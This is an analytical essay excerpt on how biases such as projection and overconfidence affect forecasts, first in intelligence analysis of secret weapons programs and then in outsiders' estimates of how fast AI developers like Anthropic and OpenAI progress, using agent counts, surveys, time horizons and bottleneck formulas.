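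A person's own choice is evidence about what other people will do. Suppose a student knows nothing about how many of her peers would wear the sandwich board and considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If she then observes m people, of whom s agree, Bayes' theorem gives an expected share of

(s + 1) / (m + 2)

Her own decision is one observation, so she should expect 2/3 of her peers to agree if she agrees and 1/3 if she refuses. The estimates of two rational students who chose differently would therefore be 33 points apart. That is more than the 17-point gap in the four stories and slightly more than the 29-point gap over the sandwich board, so the gaps alone do not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

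If both students have watched the same 20 people decide, their estimates should differ by only 1/23, or about 4 points. Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people reduce the weight they give their own response in this way. In one experiment, they told people which answer 20 randomly chosen others had all given, and people's own answers still biased their estimates. Projection is therefore reasonable when people have little other evidence, but they continue to project when they have better evidence.

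Researchers can also compare estimates with the true figures. In *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus*, a preregistered study of 1,005 people, liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how much their own political group agreed with them. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks, because if a group is evenly split and its members know only their own views, every member should expect 67 percent agreement under the formula.

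The students also belonged to the population they were judging, whereas an American weapons program is not a random draw from the world's weapons programs, though in 1947 it was the only successful bomb project anyone could study. Even a single random draw would justify little confidence. In the sandwich-board example, a student who agreed could be 90 percent sure only that the true share of students who would agree was between 22 and 97 percent.

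### Adjusting from one's own view

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose that people judge someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting in small steps, stopping at the first answer that seems plausible. If so, anything that cuts the process short should leave their judgments closer to their own view.

In one of their experiments, 96 students at the University of Chicago read about an event and then heard an answering-machine message about it, such as praise for a comedian. Sometimes the students knew that the speaker had hated the show, which made the praise sarcastic. They had to judge whether a listener without this background would hear sarcasm, so their own knowledge should have made no difference. But when they had three seconds to answer, they expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66 percent of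 messages about events they knew had gone badly and 28 percent of messages about events they knew had gone well. With unlimited time the figures were 50 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily have been chance.

A financial incentive also made estimates more accurate. The experimenters had 61 students at the University of British Columbia taste Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimate what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. Students with no incentive estimated 64.8 percent on average, while those competing for a $50 gift certificate estimated 54.4 percent. In a separate test of 32 uninformed tasters, 50 percent identified the drinks correctly.

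Time and incentives helped the students correct themselves because they already knew that the listener lacked the background and that the tasters lacked the labels. An analyst who has never seen a rival's laboratory can think for months without learning which way to adjust. The analysts of the Soviet bomb adjusted too far from the American timetable, although this theory predicts that people usually adjust too little. Epley and colleagues expect the theory to apply less often to judgments about radically different groups, for which people may consider their own view irrelevant.

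### Having to justify a judgment

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) summarizes earlier experiments in which people had to answer for their judgments. Accountability made people process information more deeply and reduced their overconfidence when predicting other people's personalities. It also reduced overattribution, the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character when the situation explains it.

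Overattribution is strong in people who do not have to answer for their judgments. Klein and colleagues had 7,197 people read an essay for or against the death penalty, told them that the student who wrote it had been assigned that side, and asked what the student really believed. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favor), they rated the writers assigned to argue in favor at 10.98 and those assigned to argue against at 4.45. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem when they read speeches by foreign officials who had little choice about what to say. Accountability might help analysts judge these speeches more accurately if it helps people judge essays.

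But the benefits of accountability may depend on whether analysts know what their readers think. If they don't, they have to prepare for objections from every side, but if they do, they can simply agree. The results that Mandel and Barnes cite do not compare these two situations, so they cannot show whether accountability would have helped in 2002, when analysts in Washington knew what the administration believed about Iraq. They also do not compare holding analysts accountable for the outcome with holding them accountable for the method. The difference matters for secret programs because the outcome may stay hidden for decades, and until then supervisors can judge only the method.

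### Training and structured methods

Training can reduce projection, at least on test problems. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including projection. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months later. The videos reduced it by about 19 percent both times. These percentages combine projection with the other biases.

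There is some evidence that such training affects decisions outside the laboratory. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019), 290 graduate students in professional programs solved a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing it was a test. Those who had already taken the training were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. But the training targeted confirmation bias, and the case file contained everything needed to reach the better solution.

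Intelligence agencies have relied more on structured methods than on training of this kind. Heuer devised the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark which evidence is inconsistent with each explanation and prefer the one with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks recommend the method.

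One small trial with working analysts, reported in two papers, gave little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that 50 analysts were randomly assigned to use the method or work without it. Those using it were less likely to take account of base rates, or how common each possibility was to begin with. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that the probabilities they gave were also less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate.

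A hypothetical example shows how an analyst can neglect base rates. Suppose 90 percent of a country's chemical plants make fertilizer and 10 percent make nerve gas. Double fences surround 60 percent of the nerve-gas plants but only 20 percent of the fertilizer plants. An analyst who sees a double fence may mark it as inconsistent with fertilizer, find nothing inconsistent with nerve gas, and choose nerve gas. But of every 100 plants, 18 are fenced fertilizer plants and 6 are fenced nerve-gas plants, so there is a 75 percent chance that the fenced plant makes fertilizer.

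Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, point out another weakness. Analysts go through the table one item at a time, so they have little reason to ask whether the items depend on each other. Curveball's reports on Iraq's mobile weapons plants could have filled almost 100 rows, though they all came from one man.

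### The Canadian forecasts

The best evidence that professional analysts can forecast well comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes collected the forecasts that 15 analysts in the government's strategic intelligence unit made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of the unit's reports gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

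Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final set, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. Discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not, was 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Senior analysts scored higher on it (0.951) than junior ones (0.909).

Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A lower score is better. The score breaks down into three parts:

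Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, 0.240, is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency of events. The analysts' discrimination removed 0.182 of it, or 76 percent. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the best forecasters removed about 20 percent.

The small miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes improved the forecasts afterward by treating 75 percent as 90 percent and 25 percent as 10 percent, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale. This reduced the typical gap between forecast probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it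 on, and advise other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records.

Underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they have to defend their work to skeptical managers and officials. That fits the experiments on accountability, but there was no comparable group of unaccountable analysts to test it. In Policy Options, Mandel gives a simpler partial explanation, that it is hard to be overconfident when one is usually right.

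The sample leaves out the vaguest statements. The analysts made 2,315 unconditional forecasts, but about 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. A fifth of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes included the forecasts without numbers and treated each as a 50 percent probability, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they scored 2,013 more forecasts, this time stated in words, and again found good discrimination and underconfidence. They found no sign that easy topics explained the results.

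### Quick judgments by security officials

Officials do much worse when they answer quickly and alone. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to everything.

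Participants were more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they thought 90 percent likely were true 33 percentage points less often than they expected, while those they thought 10 percent likely were true 22 points more often. Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to threat inflation. If he is right, officials could overstate the chance that a rival has a secret weapon simply because someone asked whether it exists, even if their agency gains nothing from the overstatement.

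A two-minute warning about overconfidence slightly improved officials' scores. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read the warning (lower is better). Even the warned group would have scored better by expressing complete uncertainty on every question.

Friedman's officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts underconfident, but the two groups differed in many ways. The Canadians were specialists who chose what to forecast, consulted colleagues and had managers who reviewed their work. The officials answered 30 to 40 questions on subjects often outside their field. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered, but it suggests that an official's first impression is a poor guide to what a careful office would conclude.

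### Scoring judgments about hidden programs

A 2022 study by Nicholas Miller, which Friedman summarizes, is the scored record closest to the cases in Iraq and the Soviet Union. Miller examined 199 judgments in American NIEs about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. The Canadian record is better, perhaps because of its subject matter. Most wars and elections happen in public, so the Canadian analysts, unlike those judging weapons programs, could often learn within a year whether they had been right.

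Secrecy can also distort the scores. Suppose analysts conclude in 100 cases that a country has no secret program, and they are wrong in ten. If four of those ten programs are never discovered, the analysts will seem to have been right 94 times instead of 90. The better a rival is at hiding its programs, the more accurate the analysts will seem. In the laboratory, by contrast, the experimenter always knows the answer, and nobody in the sandwich-board or cola experiments was trying to hide it from the students.

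## Assuming AI developers work as human research teams do

Most people who judge AI developers from outside know how a human research team works, but few have seen one that runs thousands of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multistep tasks with tools and limited supervision. Outsiders who rely on their own experience instead can misjudge how fast a developer works. A university researcher who uses public models on a small budget may underestimate its speed because she assumes it gets about as much help from AI as her own group does. Someone else may overestimate it by treating each agent as a human researcher, so that a company running 30,000 agents seems to have 30,000 extra staff.

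### The workflow that Anthropic and OpenAI describe

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports, among other measures, the share of the company's AI research and development that its model, Claude, performs at each level of a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads," AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

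Anthropic calculated these shares from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Written records may also miss some human work, such as researchers discussing an idea over lunch, which would make Claude's share look larger than it is. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because the tasks it leads may matter less than the others.

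Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check every action and pass about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Researchers also supervise the agents they start, but a company would not oversee 30,000 employees this way.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), the same month. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

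To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of tasks researchers had given agents. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reported that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own at four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October.

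Both companies reported these figures about themselves, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Anthropic staff did give a similar account to METR, the nonprofit that spent eleven weeks inside the company. According to Infobae, they told its evaluators that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work.

### Judging a developer by one's own use of AI

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that outsiders cannot use the companies' unreleased models, which are more powerful than the public ones. A professor who tries the best public model and finds it mildly helpful has therefore tested a weaker model than the companies have.

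Few outsiders spend as much on AI either. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, more than many university groups spend on everything. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but an outside group would have to pay list prices to work the same way.

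Outsiders might get less out of a model than the company that developed it, even with the same budget. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at AI companies know their models well enough to pick tasks the models are suited to. The companies also develop and test models on the kind of work they do themselves, so the models tend to be good at it.

These advantages can lead to methods that a human team would never try. An employee of an AI company said at Toner and colleagues' workshop that he was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Many of them may not have worked. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training or testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*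 (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. But if a company can test environments cheaply and discard the failures, a thousand attempts at that rate would still produce about 290 working environments. A professor whose students build environments by hand would probably not imagine that many.

### Counting agents as staff

OpenAI's job titles for its software encourage outsiders to think of agents as people. In September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern," which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A human intern who can monitor a training run can usually learn to start one. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of monitoring tasks, but at only 35 percent of tasks that involved launching a run and 25 percent of those that involved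 writing the code that runs finished models for users. So an outsider who sees an agent do one job well cannot assume, as with a person, that it can do related ones.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays also do not mean 3.1 times the output. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours and reports no problems counts as a full workday. By October, about two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peak. The counts of simultaneous agents in OpenAI's September post included agents started by other agents, so a researcher who gave one instruction could appear to be running several. Such counts are closer to measuring capacity than output.

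Human attention also limits how many agents are useful. If each agent needs ten minutes of a researcher's time for every hour it runs, a researcher who does nothing else can keep six busy, and a seventh adds almost nothing. Human colleagues need supervision too, but they can also supervise one another and decide what to do next.

Counting agents as people could instead make a developer seem slower than it is, because agents do some tasks much faster than people. A machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. One way to weigh this speed against the failures and interruptions is to ask the developer's staff what the agents are worth.

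OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, a team willing to lose up to 40 percent of its people thinks the agents multiply each remaining person's output by about 1.7 (1/0.6). The answer about computing power implies a multiplier of about 1.4 (1/0.7). A team that loses 40 percent of its people may lose less than 40 percent of its output, in which case the multiplier is smaller.

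These answers are far below what the agents' running time would suggest. In October, OpenAI's researchers each used 5.7 agent-workdays per day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, each researcher would do the work of 6.7 people, and a team should have been willing to give up about 85 percent of its headcount. But in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The agents seem to be worth more to a researcher than one such engineer but much less than 5.7 extra colleagues. Both polls were about hypothetical choices.

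### How well people judge their own speed-up

People who work with AI every day can still misjudge how much it helps. The best-known evidence is a METR trial from early 2025 (Becker et al., 2025) of 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

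That slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, and METR's next trial, which began in August 2025 with a larger group, suggested a speed-up. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, although the margins of error for both groups included no change. METR considered the results unreliable because some programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. AI probably helped those people and tasks most, so the trial is likely to have understated the speed-up. METR also notes that such trials may get more expensive as AI improves, because doing a task without it will take more extra work.

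METR therefore also ran a more careful survey, publishing the results in May 2026. Between February and April, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much faster they do their tasks with AI (speed gain) and how much more valuable the work they deliver is (value gain). The median answer for speed gain was 3x. For value gain, it was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR worded the question.

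Speed gain is usually larger than value gain because people take on new tasks once AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher who works 40 hours a week spends 2 of them having AI build an interactive chart that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. In the other 38, AI helps her do work that would once have taken 50. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 90 hours, so her speed gain is 90/40, or 2.25x. But she would never have spent a week on the chart, which is worth only about 5 hours of her normal work, so her value gain is 55/40, or about 1.4x. An outsider who hears "more than twice as fast" and doubles the company's rate of progress overestimates it by using the speed gain instead of the value gain.

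Even the value gains may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the amount of output rather than its value. Respondents also put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3x, around the time METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, but the discrepancy is another reason for caution, as is the response rate of only about 2 percent among the people METR emailed.

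METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations:

- Its staff know that people overestimated AI's help in the 2025 trial, so they correct their answers and come closer to the truth.
- They know about that trial and correct too much.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They are less free to switch to the tasks where AI adds the most value.

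METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, but nobody measured the respondents' actual gains, so the survey can't show which explanation is right. The answer matters for outside estimates because METR's staff make some of them. If they simply do different work, their answers may be accurate for METR but too low for an AI developer. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic. They may have judged Anthropic by their own experience, but they could also have reached that view from public data.

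Self-reports by company employees can err in the other direction. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee's work does not speed up the whole company's work by the same amount.

### Open-ended research and everyday tasks

Agents' weaknesses can be easier to see when nobody has divided the work into tasks for them. For example, an agent could build and run an experiment without bugs but choose a question that no specialist would think worth asking.

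METR found a weakness of this kind when it asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers. METR employees considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

The writer Ramez Naam argues that outsiders also overestimate how well agents handle ordinary work. Many rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a test set, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent chance of success. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from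 early 2026, it was about four hours.

In November 2026 Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared such estimates from public tests with what OpenAI and Google had published about agents' success on their staff's real tasks. He found that agents reached 80 percent success on the real tasks only when these were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The estimates from public tests were about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, 41 times Google's. He also found that the gap was growing.

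Part of the gap may come from the two sides timing different people. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam reports an estimate that someone who knows the field may be as much as ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might therefore count as a task of more than two and a half hours in METR's test. That would still leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold unexplained.

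The choice of success rate matters too. OpenAI's November post gives agents' success rates for two ranges of task length in each of two months. Drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two rates, plotted at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the ranges), gives rough time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
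| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

On these figures, the 80 percent horizon barely changed in seven months, as Naam says, but the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months. The agents were getting much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. Most of the horizons in the table lie outside the range of the data, so they are approximate.

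The relevant horizon depends on how people use the agents. A company that wants agents to work unattended needs them to be reliable, so Naam's figure is the better guide. But a researcher who checks the results can gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, if checking is quick. Since OpenAI's researchers still intervene often, the 50 percent horizon probably fits their work better.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. These objections don't undermine Naam's main point that outsiders cannot take a horizon from a standard test and assume that agents handle tasks of that length inside a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also concedes that public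 tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

### Why more data may not settle the argument

More inside data would correct some of these mistakes, but it might not lead experts who expect a speed-up and those who expect a plateau to agree. Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where the two groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works.

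Suppose one expert thinks the main limit on AI research is engineering (writing code, fixing bugs and keeping experiments running), while another thinks it is choosing good ideas and having enough computing power to test them. Both learn that Claude's share of led work at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Both read the figure correctly, but the first concludes that the main obstacle is disappearing and expects research to speed up, while the second concludes that the easy part is nearly finished and that researchers will soon spend all their time on the hard part.

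Evidence favors one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. If both experts had thought it 90 percent likely that agents would lead a quarter of the work by August, seeing it happen should not change how either expert rates the two theories. Rising numbers of agents, lines of code and dollars spent mostly don't help decide between the theories, because nearly everyone expected them to rise.

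Evidence about where ideas come from would be more useful, and OpenAI has begun to publish some. Its researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Experts who expect a plateau can note that people supplied almost all the ideas, and those who expect a speed-up can cite the change within a few months.

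Naam and Mowshowitz already disagree in the way the workshop's participants predicted. Both had seen METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation pointed to full automation of AI research in less than a year, while Naam put more weight on how often agents failed at everyday tasks.

They could test their assumptions by making dated predictions, which Team B mostly failed to do in 1976. For example, each could predict the share of central ideas behind OpenAI's main model in late 2027 that the company's researchers will credit to AI. If engineering is the main limit, models could improve much faster even with that share near zero. A large speed-up without more computing power would be hard to explain if ideas are the limit.

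## Reading research speed from compute, agents and code

Outsiders want to know how much an AI developer's models improve each month, but most of the figures they have measure the inputs to its research. They can estimate the developer's chips, electricity, spending and staff, and read its statements about how much of its code AI writes. The only results they see regularly are the models it releases. To estimate the rate of progress from the inputs, they have to guess how those inputs turn into better models, as analysts did when they estimated Soviet missile production from factory space.

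A developer's chip count is only a loose guide to its research progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. A developer uses some of its chips to serve customers and some for research. The paper also cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. Many experiments fail, and some ideas that work on small models do not work on large ones.

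Training compute does not even reliably show which of two models is better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

Growth rates can mislead too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. But it could have grown from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, and these would affect research very differently.

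### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 60 of them go 10 times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6, the other 40 stay as they were, and the project takes 46 days. The whole runs about 2.2 times faster, not 10. In general, if a share p of the work runs s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5. The table shows how much the result depends on p.

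| Share of work affected | That part 3x faster | 10x faster | 52x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 60% | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.4x |
| 90% | 2.5x | 5.3x | 8.5x |

A METR note from August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, quotes a real example. Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one piece of the code for training its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The formula implies that this piece had taken only about 5 percent of the training time.

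The last column of the table uses a figure from Anthropic, which tests how much faster its models can make a piece of training code run. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. The test measures the running time of one program after Claude has rewritten it. Research also includes choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, so the increase does not mean that Anthropic's research became 17 times faster in those eleven months.

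It also doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times cheaper, because engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements there. In a public contest to train a small language model the fastest, 82 improvements added up to a 33-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions. A large gain on unoptimized code is therefore a poor guide to how much AI can improve code that experts have worked on for years.

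### Code written and software released

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. A 75 percent share would mean four times as much code if people still wrote as much as before and all of AI's code was extra, but the same amount of code if AI only wrote what people would otherwise have written.

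Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found something close to the second case. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in the work of about 160,000 programmers, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. If all of that code had been extra, output would have risen by about 40 percent. According to the summary published with their data, it rose by 3.6 percent.

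Newer tools seem to add more. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before accepting. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

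AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate of the gain by April 2026 is 1.46x. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain since adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and both estimates were statistically uncertain. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start, so no method can fully separate the effect of the tools from the effect of their users' enthusiasm.

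The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra pull requests were not just old work cut into smaller pieces. But each reviewer handled about twice as many, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The study did not measure the value of the added code. Spending was an especially poor guide to output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending per developer on its main AI tool rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

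*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effect of AI tools from coding activity to software releases and app downloads. It combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on their AI use, and compared adopters with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App stores gained new apps, but downloads did not rise to match.

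The bottleneck formula can reproduce this result. A 180 percent increase makes coding 2.8 times as fast, which would raise releases by 30 percent if coding had been about 36 percent of the work behind a release. The rest would be testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. AI research has similar steps, but its results do not depend on attracting users, so the flat downloads are weaker evidence about research speed than the releases are.

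### Can research labor replace computing power?

The bottleneck formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. A team that can produce code easily might choose projects that need more code and less of everything else. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when inputs combine in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and high when more of one input can easily make up for less of another.

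For AI research, the two inputs in dispute are labor (from people or AI) and computing power for experiments. If L and K are their amounts relative to today and a is labor's current share of costs, a standard formula for research output relative to today is

output = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a). The table takes a as 0.6 and holds computing power fixed.

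| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 1 | 4.0x | 16x |
| 2 | 5.3x | 41x |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, research output has a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs, but there is no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or higher. Two people who agree on the number of agents and chips can therefore differ more than tenfold in their estimates of output if they assume different elasticities.

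Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, but theirs is between AI and human effort in ordinary software. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Research speed depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, clever design can save a lot of computing power. If the idea's benefit appears only near full size, additional researchers will mostly wait for chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite supports the second view. It estimates that improved methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues also offer an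 explanation that would favor the first view. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were looking for them, expecting more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

To help settle the matter, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

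### Feedback from better models

A better model can speed up the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this feedback would keep progress accelerating even if a company added no people or computing power. They multiply the strengths of three links: how much a better model adds to research effort, how much that effort improves the efficiency of algorithms, and how much that efficiency improves the next model. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1.

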